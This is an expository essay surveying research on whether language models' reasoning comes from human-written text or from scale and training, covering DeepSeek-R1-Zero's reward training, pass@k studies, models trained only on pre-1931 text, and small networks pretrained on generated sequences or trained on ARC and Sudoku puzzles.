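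Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the set-up used by Vafa and colleagues, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the network had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates and added some noise during training. A network given 100 past positions then represented the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit, which is how Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton. A network given only two positions represented the force almost perfectly. Two positions are enough to work out the next one from Newton's law but not to trace an ellipse.

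This evidence comes from probes, so it doesn't establish that the network used the force. Still, it suggests that networks learn whatever is sufficient for the predictions they have to make, and the ellipse was more than sufficient. The network that saw more positions predicted better over long stretches, and more data of the same kind would probably do little to make it learn gravity. A language model can learn Newton's law from a textbook, which favours the human-text account here, though it may learn the law without being able to use it to predict an orbit.

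### Comparisons with people

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), de Varda and colleagues gave models and people the same problems from seven kinds of task, including arithmetic, logic and the grid puzzles of ARC. The problems that took people longer tended to produce longer chains of thought in the models. This held among problems of the same kind and also between kinds. For both people and models, arithmetic ranked near the quick end and the ARC puzzles at the slow end.

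This match could come from imitation, since models learn from solutions written by people, who usually write more about harder problems. It could equally come from the task, since adding eight numbers takes more steps than adding two, whether a person or a machine does it. A machine that multiplies digit by digit also takes longer on longer numbers, but that isn't evidence that it thinks like a person.

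*Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition During Abstract Reasoning* (Pinier et al., 2025) compared activity inside language models with human brain activity. People completed abstract patterns while being recorded with EEG, which uses electrodes on the scalp, and eight open models did the same task. Only the largest models, with about 70 billion parameters, were as accurate as people. Types of pattern that a model represented similarly in its middle layers also tended to produce similar EEG recordings at the front of the head, with a moderate correlation.

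Any system that solves these problems has to treat patterns of the same type alike, so we should expect some agreement between the model and the brain even if they work very differently. A correlation with brain activity also does not show that the model uses the representation in question. A model that had learned to reason without human text would be a useful comparison, because imitation could not explain any remaining resemblance to people.

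## Training by reward instead of human examples

When a program checks the answers, reinforcement learning doesn't need worked solutions written by people to show a model how to reason. If models learn new methods this way, human text can't be the only source of their reasoning, but if they only get better at using methods they already had, their reasoning comes mostly from pretraining.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

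The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1*. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. They skipped the usual training on step-by-step solutions because they suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model would try. They prompted the model to write its reasoning before its answer but didn't tell it how to reason.

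The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. It included no direct credit for the quality of the reasoning.

At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. The training algorithm then scored every attempt against the others at the same question:

score = (reward − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

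Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 are wrong, the accuracy rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them about how to solve that problem, so it must already solve a problem occasionally to learn from these rewards.

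R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over 10,400 training steps. It reached 86.7 percent when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers to each question.

The model's chains of thought also grew steadily longer, although the reward did not depend on length. It increasingly checked its steps and tried alternative approaches. Partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait", called this an "aha moment" and started over. The model also sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought.

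### What the base model had already read

R1-Zero arguably discovered its way of reasoning, since nobody rewarded it for checking its work or showed it examples of checking during this training. Checking became more common because attempts that included it tended to succeed. Guo and colleagues add that written solutions often leave out checking and reflection, so a model that imitates them may miss these useful steps. R1-Zero's mixing of languages also looks more like a by-product of pursuing right answers than an imitation of human proofs. When DeepSeek rewarded a later model for keeping to one language, that model's performance fell slightly.

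The objection is that the base model had already been trained on a great deal of human reasoning, as an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges. The pretraining text contained so much mathematics and code that the model had been exposed to a "significant volume of reasoning trace data", which let it produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages also contained answers by OpenAI's models, so it may have learned some of their reasoning too. The mixing of languages may also come from pretraining, since most of the text was in Chinese or English.

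DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, and its successor AlphaZero did the same for chess and shogi. Neither program had human games to imitate, so each had to discover its own strategies. The "Zero" in R1-Zero means only that the model went from pretraining to reinforcement learning without training on demonstrations in between.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* why training by reward starts from a pretrained language model. A Go player chooses among at most 361 points, while a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens and may do so thousands of times before it reaches an answer. An untrained network would write gibberish and almost never earn a reward. Pretraining solves this problem, but it also restricts what the model tries, because attempts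 that stray far from the patterns of the pretraining text are usually nonsense, and the model learns from the reward to avoid them.

### Solving a problem once in 256 tries

Yue and colleagues then tested whether reward training adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. They used pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. If a model solves a particular problem once in 100 tries on average, the probability that it fails 256 times in a row is 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 8 percent. It therefore has about a 92 percent chance of solving the problem under pass@256, compared with 1 percent under pass@1.

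Reward training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. If a test has two problems and the base model solves each in 1 percent of attempts, its pass@1 is 1 percent and its pass@256 is 92 percent. If the trained model then solves one problem in 60 percent of attempts and never solves the other, pass@1 rises to 30 percent and pass@256 falls to 50 percent.

Something similar happened when Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on competition mathematics. These are its percentages on 821 problems that it had not trained on:

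| Training steps | Solved in one try | Solved at least once in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Given many tries at each problem on AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems and a reward-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. The researchers found the same general pattern in models of up to 32 billion parameters, and in tests of coding and mathematics with pictures. They conclude that reward training makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, but reduces how many it can find.

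Their claim that base models consistently overtake reward-trained ones overstates some of their own results. They compared six methods of reward training on MATH500, an easier test. With 256 tries, all six trained models scored slightly above the base model's 96.2 percent.

The base model could also have reached some correct answers by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64 percent chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to some of the hardest problems. For six of these problems, it was clear whether the model had reasoned out the answer or guessed it, and five of the six had at least one solution with a valid chain of thought.

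One solution printed as correct answers a problem about how many of a town's 900 residents own all four items on a list. The base model first gets a negative number, notes that this is impossible and tries again. Its second attempt leads to the equation 900 = 1924, which it also rejects. On the third attempt it gives the right answer, 73, but makes two arithmetic mistakes of 100 that cancel out. The example is good evidence that a model can re-check its work before any reward training, but it also shows that a right answer can come from faulty reasoning. The coding results are less open to this doubt, because a program is unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by luck.

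Training on examples had a different effect from training by reward. A model trained on chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, did better than its base model at every number of tries. So the smaller model could learn new ways of reasoning, but it learned them by imitating text, as one would expect from the human-text account. However, that text came from another model, which had been trained partly by reward.

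In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's writing has to change for its accuracy to improve. They tested a 4-billion-parameter base model and its reward-trained version on 120 AIME problems. They then had the base model write the solutions, but used the reward-trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was about 4 percent of all tokens. The base model alone got 10.0 percent of the answers right, the reward-trained model 19.3 percent and the combination 18.4 percent. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the reward-trained model usually did, raised its accuracy to 13.2 percent.

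This suggests that the base model could already do most of the work once the reward-trained model had made a few decisions for it. Those decisions may still require considerable skill. Each inserted token affects everything the base model writes afterwards, and the combined solutions were nearly twice as long as the base model's own. Inserting words such as "Wait" according to fixed rules did not help as much, so the reward-trained model had learned more than a habit of pausing.

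### When greater reliability becomes a new ability

On long problems where one mistake spoils the answer, as with many-digit sums, making an existing ability more reliable can in practice add a new one. A model that gets each of 20 independent steps right half the time will solve the whole problem about once in a million tries, so even 256 tries are almost certain to fail. If training on shorter problems raises its reliability at each step to 90 percent, it will succeed about 12 percent of the time. Training has then made a practically unsolvable problem solvable, even though the model could already do every step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends this view of reward training, arguing that practice on simple skills lets a model build long reasoning paths that the base model lacked.

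Several experiments support the view that training by reward can teach a model reasoning abilities it lacked before. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) cites two of them. ProRL, a study of prolonged reward training, reported large improvements on artificial reasoning tasks that the base models did badly on. Yuan and colleagues taught models to combine artificial functions, and the models could then handle new combinations that the base model could not.

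*Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the model needed the answer to the first to solve the second. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 69 percent after training on these pairs, compared with 40 percent after ordinary reward training. A model with 30 billion parameters scored 78 percent, compared with 58. These scores are averages over eight tries, so they show that a skill carried over to longer problems but not that the base model was incapable of it.

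Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the structure of models' solutions to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After reward training, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, including some whose solutions had a structure they had never seen. They learned to combine two small calculations of similar size before they learned to nest one calculation deep inside another, and some nested structures remained difficult.

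But learning two skills by reward doesn't always teach a model to use them together. In *OMEGA* (June 2025), reward training often brought accuracy above 69 percent on separate mathematical skills, but the improvement did not reliably extend to problems that needed two of them. The training made no difference on problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. Accuracy also stayed near zero on most problems that required a new kind of strategy. These results don't establish a limit for later models.

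### Habits that make reward training work

Some base models improve much more from reward training than others. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used the same reward training on the game Countdown for two models with 3 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Both played poorly at first. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60 percent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 percent.

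The researchers counted four habits in the models' written working:

- verification, or checking a result
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that has failed
- setting subgoals, or breaking a problem into smaller parts
- backward chaining, or working back from the target

Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama before the reward training began. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters generally showed them more often than the small Llama, but it still seldom backtracked, so greater size alone had not produced that habit.

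To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on 1,000 Countdown solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that showed these habits. After the same reward training, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. When the solutions instead had an empty chain of thought, or one full of meaningless placeholder tokens, Llama reached only about 30 to 35 percent, so a longer chain of thought didn't help without useful content.

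When Llama first trained only on failed solutions that still showed the right habits, it did as well after reward training as when the examples were correct. It can't have been reproducing the answers, since they were wrong. The examples taught it to try something, check it and go back, and the reward then favoured attempts in which this led to the target. This somewhat resembles Ruis and colleagues' finding that documents demonstrating a method can matter more than documents containing the answer.

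When the examples contained all four habits, the reward led Llama to verify and backtrack more, but to set fewer subgoals and work backwards less. Qwen also changed how it checked its work. Early in training it wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later it simply tried one combination after another until it found the answer. Its habit of checking probably began as imitation of human text, but became less like the way people explain themselves.

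Gandhi and colleagues also tried to supply the habits without using Countdown. They found that checking and backtracking were uncommon even in collections of mathematical web pages, so they selected pages that contained such habits and had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers. Continued pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of this text enabled Llama to match Qwen after reward training on Countdown. As a control, the same Qwen model rewrote an equal amount of text in which the habits were rare. Llama improved little with this version, so the earlier gain probably did not come from the Qwen model's style of rewriting.

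These results favour the human-text account more than the scale account, because two models of similar size responded very differently to the same rewards and a small amount of text removed the difference. But they come from small models and one number puzzle, and other habits may matter in other models or tasks.

### Varying pretraining and reward separately

Zhang, Neubig and Yue generated all the training data themselves to separate what a model learns from text from what it learns from rewards. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems, which needed between 2 and 10 arithmetic operations, and their step-by-step solutions. They then gave the model reward training at different levels of difficulty, and counted an answer as correct only if every step was also right.

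On problems with up to 10 operations, reward training made the model more accurate on a single try but no better at solving a problem at least once in 128 tries (pass@128), which is the result Yue and colleagues reported. With enough tries, the base model could solve a few problems with 11 to 14 operations, but almost none with 15 to 20. Rewarding it for solving problems with 11 to 14 operations did raise pass@128 in both ranges, by as much as 42 percent. Starting with problems of 17 to 20 operations didn't work, presumably because the model so rarely earned a reward.

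Both sides can therefore be right about the problems they tested. Ordinary mathematics and coding tests resemble material that is common in base models' pretraining data, so reward training has less to add. Artificial tasks just beyond what the base model can reliably do leave more room for improvement.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue also tested how much pretraining in a setting a model needs before reward training can extend its skills there. In pretraining, the model saw problems of all lengths in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, but only two-operation problems in another, such as teachers in a school. When the second setting made up 0.1 percent of the pretraining data or less, reward training failed to carry the model's skills over to it. When it made up 1 percent, reward training taught the model to solve even 20-operation problems there.

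The results also depended on how the researchers divided a fixed amount of computation between training on text and training by reward. In some versions, the model first did extra next-token prediction on problems of 11 to 14 operations and then received rewards for solving problems of the same kind. On the hardest problems, this combination beat reward training alone by 10.8 percent. Devoting a large share of the computation to rewards worked best for the hardest problems, while devoting most of it to text worked better for problems of 11 to 14 operations.

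Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to measure how pretraining affects later training by reward. They pretrained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, trained them further on artificial examples of reasoning, and then rewarded them for solving chess puzzles. For a given amount of reward training, they could predict a model's final performance well from its pretraining loss. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during reward training, and their rate of improvement rose roughly in proportion to the number of additional tokens.

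Pretraining changes how much a model gains from rewards, so neither pretraining nor reward training accounts for a fixed share of its final ability. Researchers who vary only one stage will credit it with gains that also depended on the other.

A large contribution from pretraining doesn't necessarily mean a large contribution from human thought. The chess models learned from games people had played, but AlphaZero learned to play far better without any human games. In the word-problem experiment, a program generated the problems and solutions from templates and rules that people had designed. The model had to learn the basic steps before rewards could help it combine them, but it didn't need to learn them from solutions people had written.

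## Models trained on old text or on no human text

If a model's reasoning comes from the human thought in its training text, changing the text should change the ability, and removing the text should remove it. Some researchers have trained language models only on text from before a certain date, which excludes everything people worked out later. Others have trained networks on sequences generated by simple programs, or on puzzles without words. Ideally, these experiments would change only the training data and keep the network size and amount of computation the same. This is hard with old text, because there is less of it and much of it survives only as poor scans.

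### A language model from 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter language model trained only on English text published before 1931. Its 260 billion training tokens came from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Talkie is the largest such model they know of, but small by current standards. Its training took about a fifteenth as much computation as GPT-3's, by the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token.

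Nearly all other language models learn from the web, or from the output of models that did, so it is hard to tell which of their traits come from human language in general and which come from the web in particular. To find out, Levine and colleagues trained a twin of talkie, with the same design and amount of computation, on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages.

The two models performed similarly on tests of language understanding and numeracy, but talkie did worse on tests of knowledge. That gap shrank by roughly half when the researchers removed questions about things nobody could have known in 1930.

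Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest of the gap comes from the subjects that old texts cover and from errors in transcription. Software transcribed every page from a scan, and talkie's copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* is full of stray symbols and broken words. In a separate experiment, they found that models trained on such transcriptions reached only 30 percent of the performance of models trained on the same texts transcribed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 percent. A modern twin trained on text with the same rate of errors would make a fairer comparison.

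The similar numeracy scores suggest that a model can learn basic work with numbers without the web's worked solutions and programming forums. They don't favour either account, because both predict them. The scale account predicts similar scores because the two models were the same size, and the human-text account does because people before 1931 also wrote arithmetic textbooks and kept ledgers.

### Writing Python without having heard of computers

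Talkie's training text ends before digital computers existed, so it should contain no programs for the model to remember. Levine and colleagues used a set of short exercises called HumanEval to test whether models like it could still write Python. Each prompt included some randomly chosen Python functions as examples, and a problem counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts worked. They compared several pairs of models, one trained on old text and the other on the web, with different amounts of training computation.

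The old-text models did far worse than the modern ones, whose training data included plenty of code, but they improved slowly and steadily as training computation increased. Their correct solutions were all either one-line programs, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to an example in the prompt.

The best of these solutions involved a cipher that moves every letter five places along the alphabet, so "a" becomes "f" and "x" wraps around to "c". The prompt contained the encoding function, and the model had to write the decoding function. It answered correctly by repeating the encoding function with a minus sign in place of a plus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions.

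That may be right, but a hundred attempts is a lot. A model that copied the encoding function and changed that sign by chance in one of every 50 attempts, on average, would have an 87 percent chance of solving the problem at least once in a hundred. It would be more informative to know how often the model made the change, and whether it did so less often when the task didn't call for decoding.

Supporters of the scale account can point to the steady improvement, and supporters of the human-text account can point to the large gap between models with the same design and computation. However, the twin's modern training text included a great deal of Python, so the gap doesn't show that the twin had learned to reason better.

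### Later facts that slip in

An experiment with old text depends on keeping newer text out. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* (2026) explains why this is difficult. Library catalogues sometimes give the wrong date, and a book from 1925 may contain a preface added in 1960. Levine and colleagues filtered their collection with a program that looks for short word sequences typical of later periods, but it missed some newer text.

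An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters had clearly learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. One published answer named Roosevelt as president in 1936, though it dated the Emergency Banking Act to 1935 instead of 1933. The 13-billion-parameter version has also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Yet The Decoder reproduces an answer from talkie that a second world war is unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away." A model's answers can therefore show no sign of an event that its training text mentions.

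Researchers can also look for leaks by measuring how well a model predicts descriptions of events. The usual unit is bits per byte, the number of binary digits needed to encode the text using the model's predictions, divided by the text's length in bytes. A higher figure means worse prediction, and at one bit per byte the model is in effect giving each character a probability of one half. Levine and colleagues measured this for nearly 5,000 descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". Talkie's figure rose for events after 1930, most noticeably for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

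The leaked facts may have made events of the 1930s and 1940s less surprising than they should have been, which could partly explain why the increase was steepest later. Descriptions of later decades also contain unfamiliar names and words, so surprise doesn't measure only an inability to foresee events. Levine and colleagues hope to use such measurements to study how well models forecast, but they call this one an early attempt.

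*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks more directly, by testing TypewriterLM and other historical models with one question about each of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. A correct answer about an event after a model's cutoff date shows that later text leaked into its training data. Correct answers about earlier events are harder to interpret, because the model may have learned about them from a leaked modern history book. A recent Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, helped select the events and scored the answers, so the test favours events that a modern model knows about.

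Further training can also let in modern influences. To make talkie answer questions, Levine and colleagues first trained it on etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopaedias and other old reference works. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its answers, and finally trained it on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in the list format of popular web articles. In a blog post also called *Introducing talkie*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts the base model as a product of out-of-copyright text, but not the chat version, because modern models helped train the latter. The base model is also the better choice for studying what a model can learn from old text.

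Willison asked the chat version of talkie for a picture of a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, a format that describes images in code. It replied that such a picture "was generated in 1860". Talkie could not have learned what SVG was, so the answer shows that it lacks the term and can make up facts, but shows very little about its ability to reason.

### Could a model from 1911 discover general relativity?

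According to The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026), Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, suggested a much harder test: training a system on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did. He would regard success as a sign of artificial general intelligence, which he defines as having all human cognitive abilities.

Talkie can't be used for this test, because Einstein completed general relativity in 1915 and people had been writing about it for 15 years by the end of 1930. A model trained on older text could be. *GPT-1905*, by a developer with the username mhla, describes a network of 3.29 billion parameters trained on about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers published before 1905. The network learned about Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron, but not about special relativity, which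 Einstein published in 1905, so it would have to discover both special and general relativity. The description reports how well the model predicts text but gives no results in physics, so we can't yet tell from GPT-1905 whether such a discovery is possible. Its training also took about a twenty-fifth as much computation as talkie's, which makes success unlikely.

Levine and colleagues suggest other discoveries as tests for talkie, including Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and patents for a helicopter (1935) and xerography (1942). They don't report that talkie has come up with any of them. In April 2026 they were training a successor comparable to GPT-3, which they hoped to release that summer. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model comparable to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT.

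A 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it may seem. Einstein proposed in 1907 that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and in 1911 he used this idea to predict that the Sun would bend starlight. Mathematicians had also developed the geometry of curved spaces that he would need. A model trained on all the physics journals through 1911 would have one of general relativity's central ideas in its training data, but a model trained mainly on English books and newspapers might not.

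In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind argues that language models can't form such ideas. He distinguishes three kinds of inference from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, as when someone runs a program to see what it outputs. Induction finds a rule that fits many cases. Abduction invents an explanation for a surprising result. Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly deduce the consequences of general relativity if given Einstein's premises, but that it lacks the means to come up with those premises.

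Zahavy's main evidence is that Einstein had very little data to generalise from. Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate, and its one known failure was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers tried to explain by proposing an undiscovered planet. Experiments had shown to about one part in a billion that an object's resistance to acceleration matches the pull of gravity on it, but Newton's theory already treated the two as equal. Einstein got further by imagining physical situations. Zahavy concludes that a machine would need something similar, and proposes combining language models with systems that simulate the physical world.

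The historical part of this argument is persuasive, because measurements that agree with Newton wouldn't lead anyone to replace his theory. But Einstein's reliance on physical imagination doesn't show that every route to general relativity requires it. Text from before 1911 contains many descriptions of falling, spinning and accelerating bodies, and Hassabis's test could help show whether a network can learn enough from them to run a useful thought experiment.

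If a model passed and the researchers could rule out leaks, the result would be very hard to reconcile with the reproduction view. Ruling out leaks would be difficult, since a single page of a later textbook might contain the central idea. A success would still be consistent with the human-text account, because the training text would include centuries of human reasoning, including the work of Maxwell, Lorentz and Mach. A failure by today's historical models would mean little, since they are small and their training text is full of errors.

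### Learning from brackets and cellular automata

Researchers can exclude human reasoning from the training data by having a program generate the data. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in meaningless sequences, then measured how well the networks learned other tasks. Most of the networks had two layers and, by the usual count for this design, about 6,000 parameters, excluding those that represent symbols and positions.

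One kind of sequence consisted of correctly nested brackets, such as ([{}]). To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Another kind simulated a stack, a pile where items are added and removed only at the top. In the sequence 123P, 1, 2 and 3 go onto the pile in order, and P removes the top one. The network then has to answer 21, the remaining items from top to bottom. Other networks learned to copy a sequence or to delete repeated symbols.

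They also used a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and that all change together according to a fixed rule. Under the rule they chose, known as Rule 110, a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 stays 1 unless both its neighbours are also 1. If the cells beyond the edges count as 0, a short row develops like this:

- 00010
- 00110
- 01110
- 11010

Longer rows produce patterns so complex that the automaton can, in principle, carry out any computation. The network is given the rows and trained to predict what comes next.

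After this pretraining, Shinnick and colleagues trained each network on a new task and compared it with a network that had the same training on that task but started from random parameters. In the recall task, the network saw 30 pairs of symbols and then the first symbol of one pair, and had to supply its partner. Other tasks were adding five-digit numbers, adding ten-digit numbers with their digits reversed, putting ten numbers in order and predicting the last word or part of a word in a passage from a children's story. These are the average percentages of correct symbols, so the share of wholly correct answers would be lower:

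| Later task | No pretraining | 4 types of bracket | 16 types of bracket | Stack | Rule 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 11.3 | 98.3 | 96.9 | 55.2 | 10.5 |
| Addition | 59.1 | 52.7 | 87.8 | 62.3 | 69.6 |
| Reversed addition | 76.4 | 35.7 | 83.5 | 34.9 | 91.1 |
| Sorting | 82.7 | 56.3 | 95.5 | 21.3 | 76.9 |
| Stories | 40.2 | 41.6 | 41.0 | 38.4 | not tested |

The gain in recall makes sense because matching a bracket and finding a symbol's partner both require looking back for the right item. But pretraining on brackets that were paired but not properly nested gave little or no benefit on the recall task, and Shinnick and colleagues can't explain why. Networks pretrained on stacks were also much worse at sorting than networks that started from scratch.

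Another experiment used a larger network to compare generated sequences with ordinary English as preparation for multiplying five-digit numbers. Some of the generated sequences were better preparation than a collection of web text. The effect was modest. The best bracket-trained version got 46.7 percent of digits right on average, compared with 42.7 percent without pretraining, and results varied by about five points between runs.

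Pretraining could also help simply by making the network's parameters a more suitable size for further training. To check, Shinnick and colleagues shuffled the pretrained parameters within each layer, which kept their sizes but destroyed their organisation. This removed most of the benefit for recall and addition, but only part of the benefit for sorting and story prediction.

The useful structure was often in the attention layers, which bring in information from earlier symbols. A network that had learned to copy sequences scored only 18.8 percent on recall after further training. When the researchers kept only its attention layers and reset everything else to random values before that training, the score rose to 99.0 percent. Evidently, the attention layers had learned to find earlier symbols from copying, while what other parts of the network had learned interfered with recall.

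Researchers have also combined parts of different networks. One combined network took its attention layers from a network that had learned to delete repeated symbols and its other processing layers from one trained on Rule 110. After further training, it scored 94 percent on recall, 80 percent on addition, 83 percent on reversed addition and 99 percent on sorting. Neither source network did well on all four. The addition scores varied a lot between runs, but the results overall suggest that a network can acquire some components of reasoning separately and without any knowledge of the world.

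In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024), Zhang, Patel and colleagues studied which cellular automata are most useful for this. They trained a separate model on each of many rules and tested the models on abstract reasoning problems and on predicting chess moves. Models trained on uniform or simply repeating patterns did poorly, and those trained on highly chaotic patterns often did too. The best results came from complex patterns that still had some structure to find. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that creating intelligence may require only exposure to complexity. That goes far beyond their evidence. Shinnick and colleagues describe the gains as marginal but consistent on reasoning tasks and modest in chess.

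The approach also works with larger models. Shinnick and colleagues cite a study by Hu and colleagues in which sequences from artificial formal languages, such as nested brackets, helped more per token than natural language in training a billion-parameter model. They also cite a computer vision experiment in which networks pretrained on altered versions of a single fractal image did about as well after further training as networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

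These findings count against the strongest form of the human-text account, because skills that support reasoning improved without training on any record of human thought. They also count against the strongest form of the scale account, because networks of the same size, with the same training on the recall task, scored from 7 to 98 percent depending on what they had learned beforehand. The data helped when it required a useful operation, such as looking back for a particular item.

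Pretraining on generated sequences gave the networks a better start, but they still needed millions of examples of each new task. Training on brackets alone didn't teach any of them to sort numbers, much less to plan a journey or judge an argument. People also chose the sequences, often because earlier research suggested that those sequences would help. A supporter of the human-text account could reasonably argue that this research explains how a network acquires a few basic operations, and that a language model still learns from human text which operations to combine and when.

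### Small networks that solve puzzles

Some networks solve difficult puzzles without processing language. In *Less is More* (2025), Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal introduced the Tiny Recursive Model. It has two layers and about 7 million parameters, roughly a hundred-thousandth as many as DeepSeek-R1.

The model makes up for its small size by using the same layers many times. It keeps a draft answer and a separate set of numbers that serve as working notes. It updates the notes six times, using the puzzle, the draft and the previous notes, and then uses the notes to revise the draft. It repeats this process, and during training a program compares the draft with the correct answer up to 16 times for each puzzle. The model learns to improve an imperfect answer without being shown any intermediate steps.

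In the ARC-AGI test, each set of coloured grids follows its own unstated rule. The Tiny Recursive Model solved about 45 percent of the puzzles in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, and about 8 percent in the harder second version, while DeepSeek-R1 scored about 16 percent and 1 percent. A variant of the small model also solved 87 percent of a set of very difficult Sudoku puzzles after training on only 1,000 such puzzles, in many shuffled versions. Doubling the number of layers made the Sudoku results worse, apparently because the larger network fitted the small training set too closely. For this kind of task, repeating a computation helped more than adding parameters.

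The comparison with DeepSeek-R1 isn't entirely fair, because DeepSeek-R1 first received each grid puzzle in its prompt, whereas the Tiny Recursive Model had already trained on the solved examples that come with the test puzzles. It had also trained on up to a thousand altered versions of each puzzle, with the colours swapped or the grids rotated, and it chose its final answers by a vote across such versions. Its score therefore shows that a small network can learn a rule from a few examples if it has time to train on them, but not that it could work out a new rule immediately.

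CompressARC, which Isaac Liao and Albert Gu presented in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), needs even less data. It has about 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. For each puzzle, it starts from random parameters and trains for about 20 minutes on that puzzle alone, without access to the answer. It solved 20 percent of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and about 35 percent of the easier training puzzles.

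The method relies on the idea that the shortest description of some data usually captures the rule behind it. For example, a row of 100 squares might alternate between black and white, with the last ten covered up. Listing the 90 visible squares takes 90 binary digits, while "alternate, starting with black" takes far fewer and also gives the colours of the covered squares. CompressARC similarly searches for a compact description of the whole puzzle, by adjusting a network to reproduce the visible grids from as little additional information as possible. The trained network then fills in the missing grid.

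CompressARC used no human solutions to produce these answers, but it still depended on human choices. Liao and Gu designed it to treat colours as interchangeable and to respect rotations and reflections, which suits the grid puzzles very well. People also designed the puzzles, with rules that other people could discover from a few examples. A sceptic might say that the human thought is in the design of the network and the test rather than in the training text.

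This is a fair description of how these networks came to work, but even on this account, they didn't learn to reason by imitating written reasoning. The designers of a Sudoku puzzle determine its answer, but the Tiny Recursive Model still had to learn how to find it. The same objection would apply to people, who usually practise reasoning on problems that someone else has designed.

A more serious limitation is that these networks have narrow skills. A network trained on Sudoku can't solve a maze without separate training, and CompressARC can't apply what it learns from one puzzle to the next. CompressARC also fails at puzzles that require counting or predicting how something will move around the grid. Neither network can take a problem described in words and decide what kind of problem it is.

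These results do not refute Rothschild's claim about language, because it concerns reasoning across many domains. To challenge it, researchers would have to train a much larger network on many kinds of non-linguistic data and show that it could solve problems unlike any it had seen. If the network failed where a language model of the same size succeeded, they would still have to find out whether the language model did better because its text records human reasoning or because that text covers a far wider range of subjects.

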